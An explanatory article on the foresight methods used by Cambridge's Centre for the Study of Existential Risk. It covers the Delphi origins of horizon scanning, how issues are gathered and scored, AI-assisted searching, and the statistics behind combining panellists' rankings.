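# Foresight methods used at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

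## What the Centre's foresight methods are and where they came from

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, or "the Centre") is an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and how to reduce them. The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. A core part of the Centre's work is finding dangers early, ideally before a new technology has done any damage. It mainly uses three methods to do this: horizon scans, in which a panel of experts searches for little-known developments and ranks them; structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements; and Intelligence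 Rising, a role-play game about the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

*Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to a House of Lords committee on the Centre's behalf, explains why such dangers are hard to assess. Floods and earthquakes recur, so an analyst can count past ones. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so there can be no earlier human case to learn from. Global catastrophes are less severe. Some authors define them as the loss of a tenth of the world's population, and others as more than 10 million deaths. They have happened, as with the Black Death, but none in living memory has killed a tenth of the population. The harm also depends on several things going wrong together, and no single specialist knows about all of them. A new disease, for example, becomes a global catastrophe if it kills a large share of the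 people it infects, it travels through transport networks, and governments fail to contain it in time.

New technologies add to the difficulty because they change while researchers are still assessing them, and data on one generation can be a poor guide to the next. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) judged the field's existing approaches not yet fit for purpose. They listed uncertainty and the need for more comprehensive assessment tools among the field's general problems.

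### Foresight, forecasting and scanning

Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures, without necessarily predicting which will occur. Forecasting is the narrower task of estimating how likely a defined event is, or what value a quantity will take, by a given date. For machines that print DNA to order, a forecaster might estimate the probability that a benchtop model will sell for under a certain price by 2030. A foresight exercise would more likely explore what could follow if every university laboratory owned one, who would be responsible for checking the orders, and what else might change at the same time. CSER classes its scans as foresight. Usage elsewhere is looser. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), written for British officials, applies the word to any specific tool for thinking about the future, such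 as horizon scanning or scenarios.

A horizon scan is a structured search for little-known developments that may become important. In exploratory scanning, people look for the first signals of something new, such as an early scientific paper on a technique not yet used outside the laboratory. In issue-centred scanning, they watch for further signals that a known concern is emerging. Disease surveillance is often issue-centred. For example, an online system that the Australian government uses for biosecurity picked up a report of oyster herpes virus, which was already known, at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Users of the system then found that other closed farms were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The Centre's own scans are mostly exploratory, which makes them harder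 to run and much harder to check, because the panel cannot say in advance what it is looking for.

### From RAND to conservation to Cambridge

The scans descend from the Delphi technique, in which a panel gives repeated anonymous judgements and receives feedback between rounds. It came out of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, recalled that RAND's first studies of expert opinion concentrated on better statistics for combining individual answers. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the step that made the method distinctive: they showed panellists a controlled summary of the group's answers and asked them to answer again. (RAND itself now gives a later date, the late 1950s and 1960s.)

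Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published their account ten years after that step, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They described the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could give. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. Researchers who study existential risk are in roughly the same position as the panel, because they cannot look up the answers to their questions and do not want to learn them by experience.

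Dalkey sorted the information behind decisions into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, the broad area in between. Delphi was a tool for handling opinion. Panellists answered questionnaires anonymously in several rounds with controlled feedback, and the organisers took a statistical aggregate of the last round, such as the median, as the group's answer. The method was meant to limit three problems that Dalkey saw in ordinary meetings: the person who talks most sways the result, much of the talk is irrelevant, and people give in to the majority.

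The case for pooling answers at all rests on a small piece of arithmetic. Suppose that the members of a group estimate a quantity whose true value is *T*, and that the median of their estimates is *M*. If *T* lies above *M*, then every estimate at or below *M* is at least as far from the truth as *M* is, and those estimates make up at least half of the group. If *T* lies below *M*, the same holds for the estimates at or above it. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, however the answers are spread. The mean has a similar property: its error is never larger than the average error of the individuals,

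|mean(*x*) − *T*| ≤ mean(|*x* − *T*|).

An analyst who cannot tell the better experts from the worse ones therefore does no worse, in this sense, by taking the median than by picking one expert at random. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. A group holds at least as much misinformation as a single member, and if all the panellists share a mistake, the median contains it too.

In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, to test whether feedback improves on simply pooling a group's estimates. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback made them more accurate. These results were evidence for the procedure, but the students had an easier task than a panel considering a technology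 still to be invented. Their questions had known answers and they had at least some general knowledge to draw on, while such a panel has neither.

RAND also published Sackman's critique, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which found conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised people to stop using it until experiments had given it a sounder basis. Later comparisons found that Delphi groups did better than traditional meetings, which answers part of this criticism. Sackman made one exception, for Delphi as an informal aid to thinking. A horizon scan is fairly close to that use, because its organisers use Delphi to decide which topics deserve attention and leave it to later research to find out what is true about each one.

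William Sutherland, a conservation scientist in Cambridge's Department of Zoology, and a group of co-authors first applied a Delphi-style procedure to conservation scanning in 2008, and the annual global scans began the year after. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010) presented fifteen emerging issues, including novel pollutants, invasive species and new biological and digital technologies, and said they expected to repeat the exercise every year. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues reported the seventeenth annual scan in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

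The conservation scientists changed Delphi in two ways. Their panel chooses among candidate topics, whereas RAND's estimated a number. Their panellists also meet to debate each issue openly between the two rounds of scoring, though they still submit and score issues anonymously, as at RAND. Dalkey's experiments seem to count against this second change, but there is a reasonable defence of it. Panellists score in private after the discussion, so nobody has to agree aloud with the most forceful speaker. Discussion is also more useful when each person knows a different part of the subject than when everyone is guessing the same almanac figure. The RAND results do not test this defence.

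The method came to the Centre through its researchers and their collaborators. Bonnie Wintle, a researcher supported by the Centre, wrote with Sutherland on how to run scans, and both worked with Rees, Shahar Avin and others at the Centre on a 2018 paper classifying global catastrophic risks. Researchers from the Centre took part in the conservation scans for 2016 and 2017, then applied the procedure to subjects closer to their own, starting with a panel Wintle led on emerging issues in biological engineering. Later exercises covered bioengineering again, global public health and, for the World Health Organization, research that could be misused to cause harm. Rios Rojas, in *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations*, acknowledged that the Centre had adapted methods from other fields and was still building its ability to evaluate how well they work.

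### The three methods

In a **horizon scan**, the organisers start with a guiding question and a panel of varied experts. Each expert proposes a few issues, which are specific developments, and submits a short summary of each. The panel scores the issues, discusses the highest-scoring ones and scores again. The result is a short ranked list, with about a paragraph on each issue and why it might matter. For the 2026 conservation scan, 26 panellists started from 96 submissions, discussed 35 at a workshop and published 15. These ranged from abandoned fibre-optic drone cables in Ukraine to the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland.

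CSER uses the term **structured expert elicitation** broadly and counts horizon scanning as one form of it. In the narrower sense, organisers begin with precisely worded questions and the available evidence, and end with a combined estimate, such as a probability or a quantity with a range around it. The Centre's preferred procedure is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which existential-risk researchers helped to develop. Panellists estimate privately, discuss their differences, and estimate privately again, without having to agree. Many of the Centre's horizon scans also use variants of this protocol, so the two methods differ mainly in what the organisers ask for. Organisers can also ask for research questions, and one modified elicitation produced 80 on the biological security of the United Kingdom.

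Unlike the other two methods, **Intelligence Rising** is a game descended from military war games and the "serious games" that governments and companies later derived from them. Avin had the idea for it after joining a three-person role-play about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, four to twelve players act as political leaders, technology executives and their advisers for about four hours, making decisions over a decade or more of imagined AI development. The inputs are the players, their roles and a set of academically informed paths along which AI might advance. The outputs are a sequence of decisions and consequences, surveys of the players, and notes from observers and facilitators. Teaching the players is part of the game's purpose, much more so than with the other two methods.

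| Method | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan | What might we be missing? | A ranked list of little-known issues |
| Structured expert elicitation | How likely or how large is it? | A combined estimate with its uncertainty |
| Intelligence Rising | How might people act? | A played-out sequence of decisions, with observations |

CSER's listed tools also include ParEvo, which groups use to write branching stories about the future, and a partly automated system for finding relevant research papers. For more distant technology, Avin and colleagues described a combination of theoretical analysis and surveys that supplies themes and milestones for later exercises.

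### What the Centre puts numbers on

CSER accepts that panellists in a horizon scan can provide probabilities, but says that in practice it tends to limit numerical judgements to the period in which an issue might emerge and how much priority it deserves for further research. Conservation panellists also score issues from 1 to 1,000, but these scores rate the issues' novelty and potential impact relative to the other candidates, not their probability.

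It makes sense not to assign probabilities during scanning, because a probability needs a defined event and at that stage there often isn't one. The 2026 conservation scan included "mirror biomolecules", mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, because their effects are unknown. Until someone specifies which effect, where and by when, a figure of 5% or 50% would have no clear meaning. Leaving probabilities out also fits the purpose of scanning, which Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on that scan, described as preparedness rather than accuracy.

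Foresight and forecasting overlap, however. An estimate of when an issue will emerge is a kind of forecast, even if nobody has defined "emerge" precisely enough to judge whether the estimate was right. A health ministry that can afford to prepare for only three of fifteen issues also has to estimate roughly how likely each one is, and a ranking by novelty and impact does not include that estimate.

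## Setting the question, choosing the panel and gathering issues

The annual conservation scans began in response to biofuel policies that had caught conservationists unprepared. In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon recalled thinking that they could perhaps have seen the issue coming if they had been looking for it. The first half of a scan involves deciding what to look for, who should look, and which of their finds deserve discussion.

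### Setting the question

Scoping means setting the limits of the scan before the search starts. The organisers write a guiding question, then decide how broad a field and which part of the world to cover, how far ahead to look, who should take part and who will use the results. For the 2026 conservation scan, the question was roughly which developments that conservationists know little about could affect biodiversity anywhere in the world in the next 5–10 years. A development could be entirely new, or an older one about to have a much larger impact.

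A short trial search can show whether the limits work. When the US Forest Service was planning a scan, the organisers found in a trial search that "natural resources and the environment" was too broad a field and narrowed it to forests.

A scan's geographic scope affects its results as much as its subject does. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) used much the same procedure and time span as the global scan, but for one country. One of its ten final issues was the spread of utility poles and pylons. Pied crows nest on them in otherwise treeless areas, and the growing number of crows threatens the species they eat. An issue like this can matter a great deal to a South African planner but have little chance of ranking highly in a global scan.

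The intended readers affect the length and form of the output. A busy official may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. A scan commissioned by a government department has a reader from the start, whereas researchers who scan on their own initiative must find one afterwards and run a greater risk that nobody follows up. Even a commissioned scan usually leaves the choice of what to act on to a later stage, according to *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, a guide to the method.

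### What makes a good issue

Sutherland and Ockendon found that the most successful issues were often specific, and they give the example of invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Because this issue specifies an animal and a place, a panellist can look up the evidence and an agency can decide whether to monitor the spread. "Invasive species are spreading" would be a poor submission, because most of the panel has heard it before and nobody could say what to do in response.

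Narrowing a subject can also reveal a new issue within a familiar one. Conservationists have worried about deep-sea mining for years, and the International Seabed Authority has already issued 31 exploration contracts. In the 2026 scan, the issue was the much less familiar possibility that the microbial communities around the mineral deposits could collapse. A panellist may just be adding a new detail to a well-known problem, so the panel has to decide at the workshop whether the issue is really new. Organisers also need submissions at a similar level of detail, since it is hard to rank ocean warming against one fungal disease of snakes.

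A good issue should be novel, plausible and potentially important, but plausible and important issues are less likely to be novel. Evidence makes a development more plausible, but more people hear about it as evidence accumulates. A large potential impact also attracts attention. Panels therefore tend to favour important problems that are already well known, and the chair has to keep redirecting them to less familiar ones.

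Candidates in the 2026 scan were strong on some criteria and weak on others. Cuts to conservation funding were certain and serious but not novel. Mirror cells, whole organisms built from mirror-image molecules, could be extremely dangerous if they evaded immune systems, but nobody has yet made the components that would let one replicate. Researchers had also screened 16,000 compounds and found several that delay flowering in a small laboratory plant. That effect was real and little known, but its importance for wild species was still a guess. The panel published the mirror cells and the flowering chemicals, but not the funding cuts. There is no correct way to weigh novelty against impact, and each panellist had to choose a weighting privately when scoring.

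### Choosing the panel

A scan can find only what a panellist, or someone a panellist asks, has come across. Suppose that each of *n* panellists has a probability *p* of encountering a particular development. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 26 panellists and *p* = 5%, that chance is about 74%. If all 26 read the same journals and go to the same conferences, they are in effect making one search, and the chance stays close to 5%. Real panels fall in between. Organisers try to raise the chance by recruiting people from different disciplines, employers and countries. They want people who think differently, but that is difficult to observe, so they use background as a rough substitute.

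Seymour and colleagues chose their 14 panellists partly for their access to different professional networks. The group included specialists in reptiles, insects and freshwater ecology, and people with expertise in environmental law, biomedical engineering and medicine. Four had taken part in the country's previous scan in 2020 and had been watching for new trends since.

The argument for diverse panels is stronger than the direct evidence that they help. *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection* (Spickermann, von der Gracht and Zimmermann, 2014) describes a Delphi exercise on the future of journeys that combine several kinds of transport. Panellists' values significantly affected how extreme their answers were, and expertise mattered especially in combination with other characteristics. A different panel will therefore probably give different answers, but the study does not establish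 that a mixed panel gives better ones. *Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020), a review of ways to identify experts, supports using their judgement to explore plausible futures, but says it is crucial to know how organisers recruited them. A stronger test would give the same scan to two differently recruited panels and, some years later, compare what each had missed.

The 2026 conservation panel's members came from universities, charities, government agencies and the British parliament's science office, but 19 of the paper's 26 authors list a British address first, and none gives an address in Africa or Asia. None lists a technology company or a computing department either, although three of the fifteen published issues were about computing: machine learning on tiny, low-power devices, optical chips for AI, and "digital twins" (detailed simulations of real systems).

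Sutherland and Ockendon had described this gap several years earlier, saying they particularly struggled to find people who understood the wide range of new technologies well. A panel of ecologists may notice a computing development late, or have trouble telling a realistic claim from a manufacturer's optimism. This is a bigger problem for the Centre because new technology is the main subject of many of its scans.

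### How 96 submissions became 15 issues

Panellists in the 2026 scan drew on their own research and canvassed other people by email, on social media and in conversation. Sutherland and colleagues estimated that they consulted about 700 people, more than 10% of them from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. They counted a social media post as one contact unless more than one person replied. In the acknowledgements, they credit people outside the author list with five of the fifteen published issues, including drone cables and weight-loss drugs.

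Each panellist then submitted between two and five issues.

| Stage | What the organisers or panel did | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 26 panellists sent in their candidates | 96 |
| Check against the scope | Removed six about current shifts in funding | 90 |
| First merger | Combined two pairs of similar issues | 88 |
| First score and shortlisting | Kept the highest-ranked, with the adjustments described below | 35 |
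| Workshop and second score | Published the highest-ranked | 15 |

The organisers first removed the six issues about funding because those changes were already happening and conservationists were discussing them widely. They then merged duplicates, which left a long list of 88. Every panellist scored all 88 issues in private. The organisers randomly gave each panellist one of three versions of the list, each in a different order, so that the same issues did not always come last, when panellists might be tired.

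They made several more changes before settling on a shortlist. They combined another two similar submissions, which came from different people. One highly ranked issue raised ethical concerns and another had appeared in a previous scan, so they replaced both with the next two in the ranking. Three more were too familiar, because more than 55% of the panel (at least 15 of the 26 members) had heard of them.

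Panellists could still argue for keeping a well-known issue, or one ranked below 37, if they thought it significant enough. They kept one issue this way. The published numbers are consistent with a cut-off at 37 after the merger and replacements, since subtracting the three familiar issues and adding the one the panel kept gives 35.

The 55% rule gives the organisers a fixed way to stop the scan drifting towards familiar problems, and the exception lets them keep an important topic that many panellists have already heard of. But the rule measures whether panellists recognise a topic, not how well they understand it. Because it only measures recognition among conservationists, a development could pass as novel even if every chip designer knows about it. That is acceptable for a scan meant to alert conservationists, but the rule is a poor test of whether a technology is new to the world.

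In September 2025 the panel met to discuss the 35 issues, with 23 people in the room and three online. Each person had looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted, so every issue had about three or four assigned readers. After the second round of scoring, the panel published 15 issues, or 16% of the original submissions. Seymour and colleagues kept a similar proportion. Their panel submitted 51 issues after about four months of searching, shortlisted 24, added one during the meeting, and chose the top 12. They then combined four of these into two, leaving ten.

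The procedure is cheap for whoever funds it. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total annual budget of the global scan at £9,000 and said they often spent less. Over the first ten scans, the Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder, had contributed about £60,000. The £9,000 budget comes to roughly £350 for each of 26 panellists, hardly enough to pay for both their time and a workshop, so their employers presumably bear most of the real cost. Even so, the South African panel could not afford to meet in person, so it met online for seven hours, with ten minutes for each issue.

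### Searching with software and language models

Searching by hand is slow and reflects the habits of the person searching. Software can cover far more text and record exactly what it covered. But Seymour and colleagues pointed out that automated searches depend on well-chosen keywords and return results that people still have to filter. They added that experts can report things that are not yet online and notice developments for which no keyword exists. Software also misses material behind paywalls or on private networks. Automation therefore suits issue-centred scans better than exploratory ones.

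Much of the recent work concerns sorting. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, tested a tool on 12 sets of records from completed health scans. An analyst first marks a few records as relevant. The tool converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, moves the records most similar to the marked ones to the top, and repeats the process as the analyst marks more. The usual measure of the benefit is the work saved by the time the analyst has found 95% of the relevant records:

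work saved = (unread records ÷ all records) − 0.05.

The 5% is subtracted because an analyst reading the records in random order could also expect to skip 5% of them and still find 95% of the relevant ones.

Schmidt and colleagues reported a theoretical saving of around 65%. This fell to about 20% when they added a rule for deciding when to stop, which is needed because an analyst in the middle of a scan doesn't know when the 95% point has arrived. Results also varied widely between subjects. With the basic version, an analyst could have stopped after reading about 39% of 1,727 clinical trial records about AI, but would have had to read about 95% of 1,262 news articles about quantum technology. Ranking by similarity works when relevant records resemble one another, but in an exploratory scan the most valuable find may resemble nothing the analyst has marked so far.

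Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory uses a system that looks for papers with only weak links to the rest of the literature, filters them by date and more than 200 key phrases, and has language models assess what remains. According to the Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a British civil service case study, analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month and found about 1% of them useful. The system now sorts more than 300,000 a month, and up to 40% of what analysts read is useful. This makes much better use of the analysts' time, but the 40% figure does not measure how many useful articles the system discards, and those matter most in a scan meant to prevent surprises.

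Language models can also propose issues themselves. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, tested seven AI systems by working backwards from known results. They gave each system an AI research topic that was well established by 2024, such as large language models, and asked which little-known lines of research had begun to grow beneath it between 2019 and 2023. The systems were supposed to use only evidence from before 2024. The answer key contained 66 research directions, which Zhou and colleagues had reconstructed from publication and citation records and checked by hand. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of a system's answers that were correct) and recall *R* (the share of the answer key that it found):

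F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The best system scored 10.1%, and no system's ten most confident answers covered more than 18.5% of the key. One common error was answering at the wrong level of detail, which human panellists also struggle with.

These scores probably understate how useful the suggestions were. Two people judged a sample of 100 answers that had not matched the key, and one found 57% of them plausible, the other 49%. But the test was also easier than a real scan, because the systems were given the topic that had become important, and some may have been trained on text about later events. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. No human panel took the same test, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

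Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, did compare language models with people, but on a different task. They chose four uses of AI, ranging from companion chatbots already on the market to a conceptual end-of-life app. Participants simulated by language models worked out the possible consequences of each product, then the consequences of those, and so on. The researchers had 42 experts and 42 laypeople do the same exercise, some with AI assistance. The simulated participants produced many more risks that affected whole institutions or societies. The experts identified fewer risks, but other specialists rated theirs as more likely. Fröhling and colleagues concluded that AI should widen the search and people should supply the judgement and context. Because the exercise started from a named product, it tested how well the models could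 elaborate on a development, not whether they could discover one.

Some organisers already divide the work this way. For the Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources found more than 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel reduced to 127 questions. That is about 63 gaps per question, compared with about six submissions per published issue in the 2026 conservation scan. A panel can score 88 short summaries individually, but not 8,000, so a wider search makes the first round of filtering much more important. In a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, the World Economic Forum (2025) found that a majority were using AI and valued it mainly for saving time. Many also worried about invented content and about its reliance on existing knowledge.

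While preparing for the workshop, the organisers of the 2026 conservation scan realised that panellists had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. They reviewed both and allowed them to go forward, but the panel examined them more closely than the others at the workshop. Neither reached the final 15. The AI-prepared issues may have been weaker, or the extra scrutiny may have counted against them. Because the panel rejected 20 of the 35 shortlisted issues, these two rejections are very little evidence either way.

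## Scoring the issues and combining the scores

Once the panellists have privately scored the long list, the organisers combine the scores into one ranking. Two scans of biological engineering used this method. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues) describes the 2017 scan, in which 27 panellists from Britain and the United States started from 70 issues. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues) describes its successor, which had 83 issues and 38 panellists from a wider range of countries.

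### The score sheet

In both scans, panellists gave each issue a single score out of 1,000 for its "suitability", a combination of plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society. As in the conservation scans, each panellist chose how to weight these three criteria. The word "plausible" was also open to interpretation. Kemp and colleagues asked panellists for plausible issues but elsewhere described the score as reflecting likelihood. An accidental release of an engineered virus from a laboratory is plausible but may be unlikely in any given year, so two panellists with the same beliefs about it could have given it very different scores.

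The long scale is useful because it leaves room to put every issue in order, even though nobody can tell an issue worth 612 from one worth 613. In 2020 the organisers required a full ordering by forbidding tied scores, so a panellist could not give 500 to everything unfamiliar. But 83 issues make 3,403 pairs, and a panellist with no view about a pair still had to put one issue ahead of the other. The harm depends on how the organisers combine the scores. A forced gap of one point hardly affects an average, but if the organisers convert scores to ranks, it counts as much as any other gap between adjacent issues.

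Panellists also said whether they had already heard of each issue. The percentage who said they had is the issue's novelty score, so a low score means a novel issue. The novelty question is easier to answer than the one about suitability, because panellists only have to report a fact about themselves.

On average, about 71% of the 2020 panel had heard of each shortlisted issue, and 69% had heard of each issue on the final list. Under the conservation scan's 55% rule, most of that shortlist would have counted as too well known. The difference is partly because the conservationists were considering optical chips and drone cables, whereas most of the bioengineering panel were considering developments in or near their own field. Wintle and colleagues had wanted issues that were relatively unknown outside biological engineering, and their paper's peer reviewers found few surprises for people active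 in the field. Organisers could better measure novelty to people outside the field by asking some of the intended readers, such as officials or doctors, the same yes/no question.

The 2026 conservation scan used three differently ordered lists to guard against the effects of fatigue. Sutherland and colleagues cited a 2011 study of judges' decisions as evidence that fatigue affects scoring, but judging cases is rather different from reading short summaries, which a panellist can put down and finish the next day. If tired panellists do score more harshly, using three orders spreads the effect over more issues but does not remove it. A separate random order for each panellist would spread it more evenly with almost no extra work. The organisers could also check whether fatigue affects scores by comparing those an issue received near the start of one list with those it received near the end of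 another.

### Turning scores into a ranking

Panellists use the scale differently. One may score everything between 450 and 650 while another ranges from 10 to 990, and in a plain average the person with the wider range has more influence over the order. The organisers of the bioengineering scans dealt with this by standardising the scores. If panellist *i* gives issue *j* a raw score of *x*ᵢⱼ, the standardised score, or z-score, is

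*z*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − mean of *i*'s scores) ÷ (standard deviation of *i*'s scores).

The standard deviation measures how widely a panellist's scores are spread around their mean. A z-score of 1 means that the panellist scored the issue one standard deviation above their own mean. The organisers then averaged each issue's z-scores across the panel and ranked the issues by those averages. The conservation organisers instead replace each panellist's scores with ranks and take the median rank for each issue.

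The choice of method can change the result completely. In this invented example, three panellists score four issues, and 1 is the best rank.

| Issue | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 | Panellist 3 | Raw mean | Mean z-score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 469 | 569 | 616 | −0.41 | 4 |
| B | 190 | 531 | 631 | 451 | 0.41 | 1 |
| C | 670 | 517 | 617 | 601 | 0.68 | 2 |
| D | 330 | 483 | 583 | 465 | −0.68 | 3 |

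Ranking the issues by their raw means gives the order A, C, D, B. Z-scores give C, B, A, D, and median ranks give B, C, D, A.

Issue A has the highest raw mean only because Panellist 1 scored it highly. The other two put it last, but their scores have a standard deviation of 25, against 250 for Panellist 1, so they have little effect on the average. Standardising gives the three panellists equal influence. Issue C then comes first, because all three put it well above their own average, although nobody put it top. Issue B has the best median rank because two of the three panellists put it first, and Panellist 1's low ranking does not affect the median.

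An issue therefore does well on z-scores if panellists rate it far above the rest of the list, and a few very keen supporters can raise its combined score a lot. Z-scores preserve information about how strongly panellists feel, but also let them exaggerate. On a list of 70 issues, a panellist who spreads scores evenly across the scale gives a favourite a z-score of about 1.7. If the panellist instead scores the favourite 1,000 and puts everything else close together near the bottom, its z-score is just over 8. Panellists have a motive to do this because they score their own submissions, though neither bioengineering paper reports that anyone did.

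Median ranks leave much less scope for exaggeration, but an issue needs support from about half the panel to do well, which is a drawback in a search for little-known developments. Suppose ten of 26 panellists understand why an obscure technique matters and rank it first, while the other 16 rank it 60th. Its median rank is 60th, the same as if nobody had supported it. The ten could make their case at the workshop only if the technique reached the shortlist or someone rescued it.

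Neither method corrects a bias that the whole panel shares. In the experience of Wintle and colleagues, broad issues tend to outrank specific ones, since a topic like "regulation of bioengineering" includes many narrower issues. To limit this, they sent panellists an example framed at five levels of detail. Level 1, research that people could use for good or harm, was too broad, and Level 5, a single symposium about pausing some of that research, was too narrow. They asked for issues near Level 3, such as changes in the regulation of "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities.

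Standardising and ranking also discard the overall level of the scores. A panellist who finds all 70 issues dull and one who finds them all urgent can have identical z-scores. The procedure will therefore produce a top 20 even in a year with no important new issues. A higher z-score in a later scan also doesn't show that an issue has become more important, because the other issues on the list have changed.

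### How far the panellists agreed

An issue can have a middling average because everyone thought it middling or because half the panel loved it and half dismissed it. Wintle and colleagues therefore measured agreement in the first round with Kendall's *W*, a statistic that runs from 0, when there is no overall agreement, to 1, when all the rankings are identical. Suppose that *m* panellists each rank *n* issues, and add up the ranks that each issue receives. If the panellists agree, some issues have very low totals and others very high ones. If they do not, the totals bunch around their average, which is *m*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2. Let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and that average. The formula, as set out in ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance*, is

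*W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the invented example above, the rank totals are 9, 6, 6 and 9 and their average is 7.5, so *S* = 9 and *W* = 108 ÷ 540 = 0.2.

For the 2017 panel *W* was 0.150, which the organisers called "substantial". This value is easier to judge as an average rank correlation between pairs of panellists, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes* gives the conversion:

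average correlation = (*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1).

With 27 scorers, the average correlation is (27 × 0.150 − 1) ÷ 26, or about 0.12. The organisers reported 210 pairwise correlations, the number of pairs among 21 people, so they probably used only 21 score sheets. With 21 sheets, the average correlation is about 0.11, close to their reported median of 0.112.

The panellists' rankings agreed only weakly. At a correlation of 0.11, one panellist's ranking accounts for only about 1% of the variation in another's. Only 48 of the 210 correlations between pairs of panellists (23%) were statistically significant. The organisers wrote that those who did agree agreed "quite strongly", which seems overstated because the highest correlation between any two panellists was 0.46.

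The conversion also shows why *W* can mislead when the panel is small. In the invented example *W* is 0.2, higher than in the real scan, but the average correlation is (3 × 0.2 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.2. The average is negative because two of the panellists agree perfectly and Panellist 1 almost reverses their order.

The organisers also reported a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁵, which is the probability of getting a *W* at least as high as theirs if every panellist had ordered the issues at random. The test multiplies *W* by *m*(*n* − 1), and random ordering would give a result of about *n* − 1, or 69 for this scan. With 21 score sheets, the actual result is 21 × 69 × 0.150, or about 217, far higher than chance would plausibly produce. The result is so high largely because there were so many issues. If the same 21 people had ranked only five issues with the same *W*, the *p*-value would have been about 0.01.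 The reported *p*-value is strong evidence that the panellists agreed more than they would have by chance, but it does not mean that they agreed much.

Legendre, in *Species Associations*, used *W* to find species that tend to occur together. If the overall test rules out complete independence, the next step is to look for groups of species that are correlated with one another. Organisers could do the same with panellists before the workshop. They might find, for example, that the security specialists largely agreed among themselves but disagreed with the plant scientists.

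Weak agreement between individuals does not make the combined ranking useless, because much of the variation cancels out when the organisers average the scores. A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of an average of *m* rankings whose average correlation is *r*:

reliability = *mr* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With *m* = 21 and *r* = 0.11, the answer is about 0.72. So if the organisers had recruited a second panel of 21 similar experts, its average ranking would probably have had a correlation of about 0.7 with the first panel's. That is high enough to distinguish issues at the top of the list from those at the bottom, but not issues ranked next to each other.

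The organisers' own tests of the first-round scores fit this. Each of the top 20 issues scored significantly better than each of the bottom 23, but no issue scored significantly better than the six directly below it, even at a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10.

For this reason, the organisers of both scans published their final 20 issues without ranking them. They still had to choose which issues to publish, and if neighbouring scores were equally hard to separate in the second round, luck partly decided which issues made the list. In 2020 the panel settled on 20 partly because the top 20 of the 41 shortlisted issues scored significantly higher than the bottom 20. But the top half of any sorted list scores higher than the bottom half, so this is little evidence of a real gap between the 20th issue and the 21st. Kemp and colleagues published all the anonymised score sheets, so a reader can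 look up the near misses or recalculate the ranking with medians.

### One score or several

The 2020 organisers considered asking for separate scores for each criterion and for estimates of uncertainty, but rejected both ideas. They thought separate scores would mean more work for little benefit, and they wanted to keep the scan comparable with the 2017 scan. They also argued that experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty, and that asking them to estimate it could encourage overconfidence.

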